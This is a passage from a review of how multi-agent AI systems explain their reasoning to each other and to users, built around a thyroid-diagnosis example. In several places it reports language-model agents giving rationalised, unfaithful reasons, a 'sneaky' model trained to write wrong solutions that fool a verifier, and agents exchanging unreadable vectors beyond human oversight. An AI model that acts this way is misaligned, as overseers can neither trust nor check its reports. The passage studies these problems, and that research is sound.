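Agents should have the best reason to talk when they have different information. In the thyroid example, neither the psychologist nor the endocrinologist could reach the diagnosis alone, however often they reconsidered. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves that agents who keep only what they agree on can throw away useful information. If only one expert had noticed the dry skin, a team that did this would discard that symptom.

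The accuracy experiments above do not test this advantage, because they give every agent the same question and the same facts. The nearest evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues, cited by Qian, who found that debate beat direct questioning when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. Results on other tasks were mixed. But the debaters were explaining to a judge rather than a fellow agent, and the facts in the article may have helped more than the reasoning around them. A direct test would give each agent part of the evidence and then, as in the experiment proposed for the cleaning robots, compare sharing facts with sharing explanations.

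## What the agents' record reveals to an outsider

An exchange of reasons leaves a record that people outside it can consult, whether or not it improved the agents' answers. Shaheen and colleagues rely on this when they say that the rich traces of the Experts' Dialogue Game make the system transparent and can help explain its recommendations to a user. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The system records what the agents tell one another.
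2. The record contains the reasons that decided the result.
3. A person can read it.
4. When a person asks a question, the part of the record that answers it reaches them.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. A system might store every message in a form nobody can read, or keep a clear and complete transcript but show the patient only a summary that leaves out what she asked about.

### What the record leaves out

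Agents' messages are easy to record. Shaheen and colleagues' web application saves the dialogue history in a database, and most systems of language models can log their conversations. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), an interview study of people who build such systems, describes these logs as critical for working out why a system behaved unexpectedly.

But a log contains only what the agents sent. According to Shaheen and colleagues, the general practitioner challenges the diagnosis of depression because it conflicts with a rule for diagnosing anaemia, but never states the rule. Someone with only the transcript can see that the general practitioner doubts the diagnosis but has to guess why.

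Agents also have no reason to state what they all know. All three experts have a rule that doctors confirm hypothyroidism with TSH and T4 tests, so they agree on those tests without anyone mentioning the rule. Only the patient doesn't know the rule, and she won't find it in the transcript. Black and Hunter's agents must include all the support for each claim, so they would have recorded the rule if they had argued for the tests.

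### Are the recorded reasons the ones that mattered?

A reason can lead an agent to its own opinion, or it can persuade the other agents. The thyroid transcript is better evidence of persuasion. The endocrinologist has two rules that fit this patient. Both require dry skin, but one also requires a family history of autoimmune disease, and the other requires four more symptoms. The endocrinologist diagnoses hypothyroidism at turn 3 without giving a reason, cites the family history rule at turn 7 when asked, and brings up the symptom rule only at turn 16, in the argument about T3. The transcript shows which rule the other experts accepted, but the endocrinologist could have started from either.

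With language models, even persuasion is hard to establish from a transcript. An agent may change its answer after reading an argument, but that doesn't prove the argument caused the change. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o often changed its answers when it reconsidered them alone.

In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the stated reasons, beliefs and actions of language-model agents playing Texas Hold'em poker. Before each action, an agent wrote a short rationale and filled in a structured record of its intended action and the evidence behind it. It also kept a profile of each opponent, with scores for traits such as aggressiveness. A rule-based program and a language model then checked the stated reasons against the action and facts about the game, such as the estimated strength of the agent's hand.

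The checks classed most explanations as faithful before any shared cards were dealt. After that, they classed many more as "rationalised", meaning that the explanations contradicted the facts, were implausible or left out something relevant. The proportions stayed similar through the three later stages of the game. Wang and colleagues conclude that stated reasons become less faithful as decisions become more complex.

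Their checks measure consistency, which is not quite the same as faithfulness. An agent could fail by honestly reporting that it had misjudged its hand, or pass by making up a sensible reason. The checks also became less reliable after the shared cards appeared, so some of the apparent decline may come from the auditors. Even over the whole game, the faithfulness scores from individual language-model auditors correlated at only 0.29 to 0.39 with those from the rule-based program. The agents wrote their reasons for the log, not for the other players, so the study doesn't show whether agents give one another more faithful reasons.

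The opponent profiles are better evidence of what drove the agents' decisions than the agents' own accounts, because Wang and colleagues tested the profiles' effect by changing them. Altering a single trait score, with everything else held fixed, changed about 26% of decisions, and the shifts went in the expected direction almost 90% of the time. This suggests that an outsider learns more from the data an agent consults when it decides than from its account of the decision. BDI agents' traces provide such data by design, since they contain the beliefs the agents' plans depend on.

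A transcript can also become less informative when designers improve the system. Khatri, Cusimano and colleagues (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Redesign*, had five copies of a language model grade 72 school essays on a six-point scale. One proposed a score, one gave evidence, one connected the evidence to the score, one could object and one made the final decision. The final score matched the human experts' score on 20 essays. In those debates, the agents tended to elaborate on the essay, justify their points with the marking criteria and agree. In the other 52, they more often proposed scores, challenged them and responded without consistently citing the criteria. A reader who knew this pattern could have used the form of a debate as a clue to whether the score was right.

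Khatri and colleagues then rewrote the instructions so that agents had to tie their evidence to specific criteria. The number of correct scores rose to 29, with 17 essays newly right and 8 newly wrong. The agents' language changed much more than their accuracy:

| Turns containing each type of move, out of 360 | Original instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | 52 | 225 |
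| Agreement | 139 | 159 |
| Objection | 57 | 12 |
| Response to an objection | 43 | 5 |

After the change, debates that produced right and wrong scores had almost identical patterns. Khatri and colleagues count this as a success because the debates behind wrong scores had become more like those behind right ones, but they acknowledge that the new instructions may simply have made every debate sound well grounded. Either way, most scores were still wrong, and an outsider could no longer use these patterns to spot them. A reader could still compare each cited criterion with the essay, but that is close to marking the essay again.

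### Text that helps machines and tires people

The thyroid transcript is short and in plain English, but text can be useful to a machine without being either, as Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* They trained four small language models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time. The training examples paired correct answers with one of several kinds of reasoning: the original reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek R1; a summary of it in under 100 words; an explanation written afterwards; or steps from a conventional program that were certain to be correct.

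Training on R1's original reasoning produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. The program's correct steps were among the least useful training data. Bhambri and colleagues then showed each kind of reasoning to 25 people, who rated it on five-point scales.

| What people rated | R1's reasoning | Summary | Later explanation | Program's correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether they understood the model's reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
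| Whether every step was easy to follow | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| How much mental effort the task took | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The reasoning that worked best for training models was the hardest for people to read. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use such reasoning only to improve performance and should produce explanations for users separately.

This is only indirect evidence about conversations between agents, because learning from thousands of examples is different from reading another agent's message. People also rated their own understanding, which they often misjudge. Still, the study shows that one text may not serve both audiences well. A summary solves most of the readability problem, since people rated summaries about a point higher than the originals. But another model writes the summary, and it may leave out an important step in the original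 reasoning.

### Agents that exchange vectors

Some agents communicate without text. A language model works internally with vectors, which are lists of numbers. To send a message, it normally turns these into words, and the receiving model turns the words back into vectors. In latent communication, the sender passes its vectors directly to the receiver.

*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews eighteen works on agents that send each other internal data instead of words. Some methods send embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the model's input. Others send hidden states, the vectors that one layer of the model passes to the next. Many send the key-value cache, the stored results of processing a text, so that the receiver can continue as if it had read the same text. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system using hidden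 states that did better than both single agents and models trained to reason in words. Newer methods send smaller messages. For example, the one in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends cached data from a single layer.

Agents may exchange hidden states instead of text because doing so is faster and can convey more information. According to Liu, choosing one word or part of a word from the model's vocabulary conveys at most about 17 bits, while a single hidden state can hold over 40,000. The sender can use some of that capacity to convey the alternatives it considered and how likely each one seemed. An outsider would often like to know these things but can't read them in a hidden state.

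The designers may not know what the messages do either. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) replaced the sender's message about the current question with its message about a different one. If the receiver does as well with the wrong message, the content of the right one didn't matter. This test is finer than the removal test because it separates the effect of the content from the effect of receiving any message.

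| Model and task | Total change in accuracy from the message (points) | Change with a message about another question | Further change from the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school maths | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, school maths | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, harder maths | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |

On the harder problems, more than half of the gain remained when the message was about a different problem. The smaller model's result on school maths combines two effects that nearly cancel out, so it looks like no effect. These tests used only 100 questions for the smaller model and 60 for the larger one on school maths, so the exact figures could change. They still show that researchers can find out whether an unreadable message mattered, but not what reasons, if any, it contained.

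Liu describes a compromise in which agents exchange vectors with each other and use text wherever people need oversight, such as for final answers and justifications. Users would still receive a justification written at the end, but they would have no readable transcript of the agents' exchange to compare it with. The problem is limited for now, because the methods need access to the internals of both models, and text remains the better choice for agents that belong to different organisations.

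### From the experts to the patient

Even a complete and readable transcript may not help the person who asks. Shaheen and colleagues propose a two-stage design. The experts first hold a discussion that produces the agreement store. A separate program then answers the user's questions from that store, for instance through the dialogue that Stepin and colleagues designed for questioning a classifier.

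This has practical advantages. The patient doesn't have to read 19 turns and a dispute about hormone tests. Developers can change the program that talks to her without changing the experts. That program also doesn't need access to the experts' private knowledge. Only five of the experts' combined twelve rules enter the store. If the experts were programs from competing clinics, this privacy could determine whether they took part.

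The store omits much of what she might want to know. Using its contents at the end of the published example, the system would have the following material for her questions:

| The patient's question | In the agreement store | In the full transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Why do you think it is my thyroid? | Dry skin, family history and the rule that connects them to hypothyroidism | The same, and the challenge that prompted it |
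| Could it be depression? | Nothing | The psychologist's diagnosis, the reason for it and the objection |
| Do I need a T3 test? | Rules about when doctors need T3, but no recommendation | The proposal, the general practitioner's support and the endocrinologist's objection |
| Why do I need a blood count? | Only the recommendation | The general practitioner wants to rule out conditions such as anaemia |
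| Why should I walk more? | Only the recommendation | The psychologist recommended it along with the diagnosis of depression |

She can find a good answer to her main question in the store. The missing diagnosis matters because, if her blood tests come back normal, her physician will want to know which other illness the experts considered and why they dropped it.

The store also keeps recommendations apart from the reasons for them. It contains a recommendation for a TSH test, but the experts never stated the rule that connects this test to hypothyroidism. The only rules in the store that mention TSH concern an overactive thyroid and a form of hypothyroidism without the usual symptoms. A program that searched the store for a reason could tell the patient that she needs the test because her thyroid may be overactive, which is nearly the opposite of her diagnosis. It would find no reason for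 the advice to walk, and a language model in that position might invent a plausible one.

The store also doesn't record who proposed an item, who challenged it or who gave way. A diagnosis that all three experts agreed on immediately would look the same as one that two of them accepted after an argument.

These losses come from using the agreement store as the only link between the stages. Shaheen and colleagues' application already saves the whole dialogue, so the second program could answer from the store by default and search the transcript when the patient asks about an alternative or a disagreement. That would keep answers short but give up some privacy, because the transcript shows what each expert said and got wrong.

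### One log, three levels of explanation

In *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025) keep the whole log and build explanations from it for different readers. In their example, a household robot fetches beer for its owner, within a daily limit set by the health department, but one day it refuses.

| Level | Reader | Account of the refusal |
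|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Developers | Twelve events, including the start of a reasoning cycle, the plan the program selected and the message it sent |
| Design | Software designers | The goal of giving the owner a beer had no applicable plan, so the robot used the plan "too_much_beer" to handle the failure |
| Domain | Users | The robot found that it could not meet the request because of the daily limit |

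Each level has its own list of events and its own rules for which events explain others. Mapping rules turn patterns of events at one level into single events at the level above. Every event at a higher level must come from at least one event below it, and explanations at different levels must be consistent. So if the explanation given to the user is that the limit caused the refusal, the log events behind the limit and the refusal must be connected in the same way.

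Unlike the agreement store, this method simplifies the record for one reader but keeps it for the others. A user who doubts an explanation could ask a developer to trace it back to the log. The interviews in *So There's a Catch-22 Here* also suggest layers of transparency suited to developers, users and institutions.

The user-level explanation still depends on someone's interpretation. The design-level account of the refusal includes a plan called "too_much_beer" but not the limit itself, so a person has to tell the system what using that plan means to the owner. If a programmer later used the same plan for another purpose, the robot would give the wrong reason unless someone also updated that interpretation.

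A higher-level explanation can also hide a mistake. The printed program sets the limit at ten beers, but it refuses only when it has already served more than ten. It therefore serves an eleventh, and at the next request tells the owner that it may not give more than ten a day. This explanation correctly gives the limit as the reason for the refusal, but only someone who reads the rule or counts the bottles will notice the error.

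Yan and colleagues' prototype covers the two technical levels. A 2026 summary of the work, *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, still lists the users' level as future work. So far, the method explains only individual agents. To apply it to the thyroid experts, developers would need to define events that span several agents, such as "the group considered depression and rejected it", and write a rule for recognising them in the log.

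A log can also be filtered by participant. In *Targeted and Traceable Investigation of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogue via Semantic Bundling*, Hua, Coscia and Endert (2026) turned a set of agent conversations into a network of people, things and relationships, then summarised only the part around one agent. They found this better than reading the raw conversations for working out what that agent had done. It would suit a physician who wanted to know what the endocrinologist had contributed, but the patient would first have to know which participant to ask about.

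### Keeping the models apart

Bandara, Hewa and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning*, take the opposite approach to transparency by keeping the models from communicating with one another. Several different models receive the same input and answer separately. The system saves every answer word for word, so a person can see where the models agree and disagree. Another model then compares the answers, removes claims it classifies as unsupported or unsafe, and writes the final result. Bandara and colleagues have applied this method to news podcasts, dental images and psychiatric diagnosis, among other tasks.

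If the thyroid experts worked this way, each would receive the patient's full history. The psychologist would report depression and the endocrinologist hypothyroidism. The general practitioner might offer no diagnosis, because its rule for anaemia requires cold hands, which nobody has reported. A physician could see at once that the experts disagreed.

The physician would not learn how either expert would answer the other. In the discussion, the endocrinologist objects to the psychologist's reasons and the psychologist concedes. Separate reports contain two opinions and perhaps the reasons for each, but nobody tests those reasons or changes their mind. The model that writes the final result has to settle the disagreement, and it is as uncertain as it was for the poker players whether its stated reasons are the real ones. It also has instructions to discard outliers, and if two experts had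 diagnosed depression, the endocrinologist's correct answer would have been the outlier. The physician could still find that answer, but only in the saved reports.

Agreement among agents means more when they answer separately. Zhang and Emu cite work by Huang and colleagues showing that agents that communicate may agree because they influenced one another, and that a method that treats the share of votes as confidence wrongly counts this agreement as evidence. From the final answers alone, an outsider can't tell three independent opinions from one opinion that two other agents adopted.

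Designers can combine the two approaches. Agents in a multi-agent debate already answer separately before they read one another's reasons, so the system only has to save those first answers and show them alongside the discussion. The thyroid experts could also answer separately first, once the psychologist had presented the patient's history. The physician would then see which argument settled the diagnosis and that only one of the three experts had initially proposed that diagnosis.

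## What can be verified, and by whom

A physician who can read the thyroid experts' first answers and their whole discussion still has to decide how much of it to rely on. There are four things the physician might want to check:

- **Protocol:** did the agents follow the rules of the dialogue?
- **Sincerity:** does each speaker believe what it says?
- **Faithfulness:** does an explanation give the reasons that in fact produced the result?
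- **Correctness:** is the conclusion true?

A system can pass any one of these checks and fail another.

| What holds | What fails | How this could happen in the thyroid case |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Sincerity | The psychologist says "Okay" to the objection against the T3 test but still privately thinks the patient needs it |
| Sincerity | Faithfulness | The endocrinologist cites the rule about dry skin and family history, and believes it, but reached the diagnosis from the rule about five symptoms |
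| Faithfulness | Correctness | The psychologist gives the real reason for diagnosing depression, but the patient has an underactive thyroid |
| Correctness | Protocol | The general practitioner asks for a justification of depression, and the psychologist ignores the request and diagnoses hypothyroidism. The diagnosis is right, but the rules require an answer to the request first |

Anyone with the transcript and the rules can check whether the agents followed the protocol. A laboratory can help check the diagnosis by measuring TSH and T4, since all three experts have a rule that high TSH with low T4 means hypothyroidism. Sincerity and faithfulness depend on what went on inside an agent, which a transcript doesn't show.

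Even the protocol check has gaps in the Experts' Dialogue Game. An agent may vote to end the discussion only if it finds no conflict or objection in the dialogue, as represented by its own commitment store. The endocrinologist votes to end at turn 10 but doesn't explain why the T3 test is unnecessary until turn 16. The vote seems legal, because the T3 test was never in the endocrinologist's store. An observer can look for contradictions in that store but can't tell whether the endocrinologist was withholding an objection. The observer also can't fully check the final list of recommendations, because the closing rule excludes "conflicts" from the list without defining them.

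### When the meaning of a message depends on belief

The Experts' Dialogue Game doesn't require sincerity. Shaheen and colleagues require only that a diagnosis or reason be relevant to the topic, and that anything an agent agrees to already be in someone's commitment store. FIPA, a standards body for agent software, had earlier set stricter rules by defining messages in terms of agents' beliefs and intentions. To send an "inform" message properly, an agent must believe its content and, as Chopra and Singh (2012) point out in *Agent Communication*, believe that the receiver doesn't already know it. Under this definition, the general practitioner could not properly read the agreed diagnosis back to the group for the record.

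Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, asked how to test whether a program obeys such a definition. Checking that its messages are well formed is trivial. Checking their meaning requires showing that the program sends "inform" only when it believes the content, and nobody knew how to attribute beliefs of FIPA's kind to programs. A BDI agent has a list of beliefs, but other developers usually can't see it, and the label "beliefs" proves little if the rest of the program doesn't use the list. In *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages* (2000), Wooldridge calls a definition verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it, a standard that FIPA's definition doesn't meet.

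Wooldridge's 1999 solution replaces belief with a kind of knowledge that one can attribute to any program:

1. An agent's local state consists of its current position in its program and the contents of its memory.
2. Two states of the whole system look the same to an agent if its local state is the same in both.
3. The agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every state that looks the same to it as the current one.
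4. The agent may send "inform" only if it knows the content. It may ask whether something is true only if it knows neither that it is true nor that it is false.
5. To check the agent, someone translates the programs of all the agents into logical formulas that describe how the system can run, and proves from these that the agent obeys the rules.

This makes the definition checkable only by someone who has the programs. If the thyroid experts came from competing clinics, the clinics would probably not share their code, and the patient's physician could not do the proof from the transcript.

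The new rule is also stricter than sincerity. Anything an agent knows in this sense is true, because the current state always looks the same as itself. An endocrinologist program that diagnoses hypothyroidism from five symptoms would obey the rule only if those symptoms never occurred without hypothyroidism. A sincere program that was occasionally wrong would break it. In medical diagnosis, the physician would want to check separately whether the program is sincere and whether it is correct, but the rule combines the two checks.

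### Meaning as a public commitment

Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* defines a message by the commitments it creates. Raising a hand in an auction counts as a bid, whether or not the person meant to bid. Similarly, an agent that asserts a diagnosis becomes answerable for it, whatever the agent believes.

Singh takes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas the idea that every message makes three claims, and turns each into a commitment. In the notation, C(*x*, *y*, *p*) means that agent *x* is committed to agent *y* that *p* is true, and *G* is the group in which they communicate. If the endocrinologist (*x*) informs the psychologist (*y*) that the patient has hypothyroidism (*p*), the commitments are as follows:

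| Claim | What the endocrinologist is committed to | Notation | How others can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | The patient has hypothyroidism | C(*x*, *y*, *p*) | Order blood tests |
| Subjective | The endocrinologist believes this | C(*x*, *y*, *x* believes *p*) | Look for contradictory statements |
| Practical | The endocrinologist has reason to know it | C(*x*, *G*, if *x* informs *y* of *p*, then *p*) | Ask for a justification |

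An observer can record these commitments as the agents create, change and cancel them, and then check whether the agents keep them, without needing anyone's code. The general practitioner's request to justify hypothyroidism also has a precise role under this approach, which is to challenge the practical claim.

Chopra and Singh compare commitments with two other approaches. If a protocol specifies only the order of messages, compliance is easy to check, but a violation may not matter. For example, an endocrinologist who objected to the T3 test without first asking about it would violate the protocol but might not harm the patient. If the meaning of messages depends on what agents believe, Chopra and Singh call compliance "unverifiable". With commitments, an observer checks whether the agents did what they publicly said they would do.

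By 2011, this view had wide support. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (2011), Chopra, Artikis and seven other researchers agreed that meaning in open systems must rest on social concepts rather than mental ones, but disagreed about which social concepts to use. Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis argued that commitment alone isn't enough, and that a theory of communication must also cover competition and deceit.

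Singh acknowledges that public commitments don't show whether an agent is sincere. Contradictions may expose a lie, but an agent that lies consistently won't be caught this way. Singh therefore concludes that the subjective claim is unusable in open systems. In *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, Singh distinguishes taking a position on a fact from undertaking to bring something about. An agent can take a position for the sake of argument, so the psychologist's commitment to depression isn't evidence that the psychologist believes it. If the psychologist had undertaken to order the blood tests, the others could check whether the order arrived.

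The three commitments can also hold when an explanation is unfaithful. Suppose the endocrinologist based the diagnosis on the five symptoms but cites the family history. The diagnosis is true, and the endocrinologist believes it and has good reason to, so all three commitments hold. Singh could add a fourth, that the stated reasons are the ones the agent used. But an observer could confirm this only by looking inside the agent, which commitments were supposed to make unnecessary.

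A commitment gives other agents something definite to challenge if they doubt it is correct, but it doesn't ensure that any of them will. If nobody orders the blood tests, a wrong diagnosis can go uncorrected, and the record will show no violation.

### What a trace guarantees

An observer needs evidence from inside the agent to check whether an explanation is faithful, and a BDI agent's trace can provide it. In Winikoff's method, a fixed procedure computes the explanation from the agent's plans and trace. The program can't choose a plan whose condition fails, so if the explanation cites a belief as a condition of the action, the agent held that belief and could not have reached the action by that route without it. Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* also uses the agent's plans and trace to answer questions of the form "why X rather than Y?"

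Anyone who has the same plans, trace and question can repeat the computation and compare the results. The guarantee holds only if the trace is complete and unaltered and the method handles every kind of plan that the agent used. Even then, the explanation describes what the agent believed, so a rover misled by dust on its camera would give a faithful explanation of a mistake. Outsiders may also lack access to the trace, which the system's owner usually keeps. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes verifiable logging among the safeguards that language-model agents will need in critical settings.

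A language model has no list of plans and conditions from which a program could compute its reasons. If a physician asks why it diagnosed hypothyroidism, it generates the answer as it generates any other text, and nothing in this process ensures that the answer matches the computation behind the diagnosis. The answer may match, but the physician can't tell by reading it. The poker players in *TriEx* often gave reasons that contradicted the facts of the game.

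Researchers can test some of a model's claims about itself by removing part of its input. If its explanation attributes a hypothyroidism diagnosis to dry skin, they can delete the mention of dry skin from the patient's notes and see whether the model makes that diagnosis less often. This requires access to the model, which a patient or another company's agent may not have.

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, offer a compromise for language-model agents. Their system explains an agent from the log of its actions and what it observed, including the results of the tools it used. It first divides the user's goal into separate requirements. Then, at each step, it records three things about each requirement:

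- whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled
- whether the agent's own notes or inputs support this
- whether anything returned by a tool or the environment supports it

These three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways. In four of them, the agent's behaviour fits the evidence because it either treats the requirement as settled and has at least one kind of support, or treats it as open and has none. The other four are mismatches. Suppose an agent has to confirm hypothyroidism with TSH and T4 tests, but the log contains only a TSH result. If the agent reports that both tests confirm the diagnosis, it has treated the T4 requirement as settled without evidence. If the T4 result then arrives and the agent orders the test again, it has overlooked evidence it already had.

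A conventional program allows the system to mark a requirement as satisfied only if it cites a supporting passage in the log, so a reader can look up the basis for every such statement. But a language model proposes the passages, and a cited passage may be irrelevant. The agent's own notes also count as evidence. If it had earlier written, without any basis, that the T4 result was low, a later report repeating this would count as consistent with the evidence.

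People and language models judged the resulting explanations more faithful and more complete than those of a model that just read the log and explained it. "Faithful" means faithful to the log, which records what the agent did but not the computation that led it to act. Vineis and colleagues say they don't assess whether the agent's final answer is correct.

### Different questions, different explanations

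A system can give two users different explanations even when it computes every answer from the same trace. In Dennis and Oren's dialogue, a user who questions each condition for the rover's second drive learns that the terrain became unsafe, but one who accepts the first few statements may not find this out.

Luo and colleagues' chatbot also varies its explanations, changing the reason it gives for drinking water according to which statements the user marks as understood. If the thyroid patient asks why she needs a blood count and her physician asks whether the experts considered depression, they will learn about different parts of the discussion. Both answers could be accurate and still leave them with different impressions of how certain the diagnosis was.

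An auditor can't find out what the system told the patient just by asking it again. The auditor needs the patient's questions in order, any feedback she gave and the answers she received. A rule-based system should give the same answers if the auditor repeats the patient's side of the conversation exactly, but a language-model chatbot may not. Saving the conversation solves this problem, though the auditor still has to check the answers.

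In Winikoff's method, an answer to "why this rather than that?" is a shortened version of the full explanation. An auditor can compute the full explanation once and check the answer given to each user against it. If a language model instead generates each answer on the fly, the auditor has no full explanation to check it against.

This variation also makes experiments harder to repeat. Researchers can give every participant the same written explanation, but participants who question a chatbot each get a different one. If one group learns more than another, the reason may be the chatbot or the questions its users happened to ask.

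Explanation between agents also depends on questions, such as the endocrinologist's question about T3. Those questions are part of how the system reached its result, so a complete record of that process includes them. But each new user can start another dialogue, which may produce a different account of the same result.

### Making answers easier to check

Developers can also train a model to write answers that others can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions to school maths problems were correct. They rewarded a larger model for writing correct solutions that the verifier accepted and, in a "sneaky" role, for writing wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They then repeated the process so that the verifier learned from the wrong solutions that had fooled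 it.

As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions. Training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder to follow. Here, text written to convince a weaker machine also suited people. This is more hopeful than the finding by Bhambri and colleagues that the reasoning most useful for training a model was the hardest for people to read.

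The same training made people worse at judging the sneaky solutions. A model that has learned what convinces a checker can use that knowledge to mislead. The method also needs problems with known answers, because the verifier learns from examples of right and wrong solutions. School maths has plenty of these problems, but a hospital may never learn whether some of its diagnoses were right.

In a debate, each side can help the judge find errors in the other's argument. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. When the judges were weaker language models,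 the figures were 76% and 48%.

Judges without help had no information about the story, so some of this gain must come from the quotations rather than the arguments. Comparing debate with advice from a single model is a fairer test of the format. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, with people judging factual claims about COVID-19. Judges were about 10% more accurate after a debate than after consulting one adviser. The benefit was larger for people with mainstream views about COVID-19 than for sceptics. Kenton and colleagues found mixed results for debate on other kinds of task.

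Debate is meant to help a judge reach the correct answer, and it depends on the judge being able to tell which objections are sound. It doesn't require debaters to be sincere, since at least one has to defend an answer whether or not it believes that answer. It also doesn't test faithfulness, because a debater can use any argument that helps its side.

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions when they help people check the answer. Both methods are meant to make checking easier, but neither makes a model's account of its own reasoning more reliable. A model trained in this way might reach an answer one way and then write up a different solution that is easier to check. For a maths problem, a solution the reader can check may be enough.

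### Quick to verify, hard to explain

A recent mathematical result could be verified without an explanation, but mathematicians still wanted one. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant, such a map can be undone near every point. The conjecture is that the map can then be undone everywhere, so two different points never have the same image.

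In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports that he did so in a casual social media post and that he had used the language model Claude Fable 5. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), which has the same date as the announcement, verifies the counterexample with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

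Part of the check takes only a few lines. The map turns three numbers (*z*₁, *z*₂, *z*₃) into three others, the last of which is

2*z*₁ − 3*z*₁²*z*₂ − *z*₁³*z*₃.

At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), this coordinate is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and at (0, 0, −1/4) it is also 0. The other two coordinates match as well, so the map sends both points to (−1/4, 0, 0) and therefore has no inverse. A longer but routine calculation shows that the Jacobian determinant is always −2, so the map meets the conjecture's condition.

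The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls this an "extremely quick verification" but says that the example looks like a "massive miracle" when presented this way. For a map of this size, the determinant could have had more than a thousand terms that vary from point to point. The calculation confirms that they all cancel but doesn't explain why.

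Tao's explanation, which draws on the work of others, builds the map from a simpler operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one:

1. The product is a cubic polynomial. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial. Three different starting pairs therefore give the same product, so one can't undo the multiplication everywhere.
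2. Tao requires the linear and quadratic polynomials to have no root in common, and fixes their scale. After a small change to both, one can still tell which root of the product belongs to the linear polynomial. So one can undo the multiplication near any particular pair.
3. This operation involves too many dimensions, so Tao restricts it to a three-dimensional part. If one chooses this part well, a polynomial change of variables turns it into ordinary three-dimensional space, and the operation becomes the counterexample.

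Tao can verify the last step by calculation but has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it, so even the explanation contains a step that readers can check more easily than understand.

Of the four checks, only correctness matters for accepting the counterexample. Nobody has to trust Fable or know whether it could faithfully describe how it found the map. Tao's explanation covers why the map works, not how Fable found it. It is valuable because it shows mathematicians what makes the example possible, which may help them find other counterexamples or study the still-open two-dimensional case.

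Agents working on problems of this kind could send one another answers in a form the receiver can check, and ask for reasons only when they need to build on the result. The thyroid experts can't do this, because blood tests can support or undermine their diagnosis but no short calculation will prove it. They have to judge one another's reasons.

### The two uses compared

The scores below apply to a system that saves all its messages and has agents from different developers. "Good" means an outsider with those messages can do most of the check, "partial" means the outsider needs something more, and "poor" means no reliable method exists.

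| Check | Inter-agent explanation | User dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | **Good** if the rules are precise. Anyone can compare the messages with them | **Good** for a formal dialogue game. **Poor** for a chatbot that has no rules to follow |
| Sincerity | **Poor.** Contradictions can expose a lie, but consistency doesn't prove honesty | **Poor**, for the same reason |
| Faithfulness | **Partial** for BDI agents, whose traces show what led each of them to its view. **Poor** for language models, although changing their inputs can test particular claims | **Partial** if the system computes its answers from a trace that an auditor can obtain. **Poor** if a language model describes its own reasoning |
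| Correctness | **Partial.** Other agents can find errors before the result is final, but confirming it usually takes outside evidence, such as a blood test | **Partial** if the answer comes with something the user can check. Otherwise **poor**, because the user has to solve the problem again |
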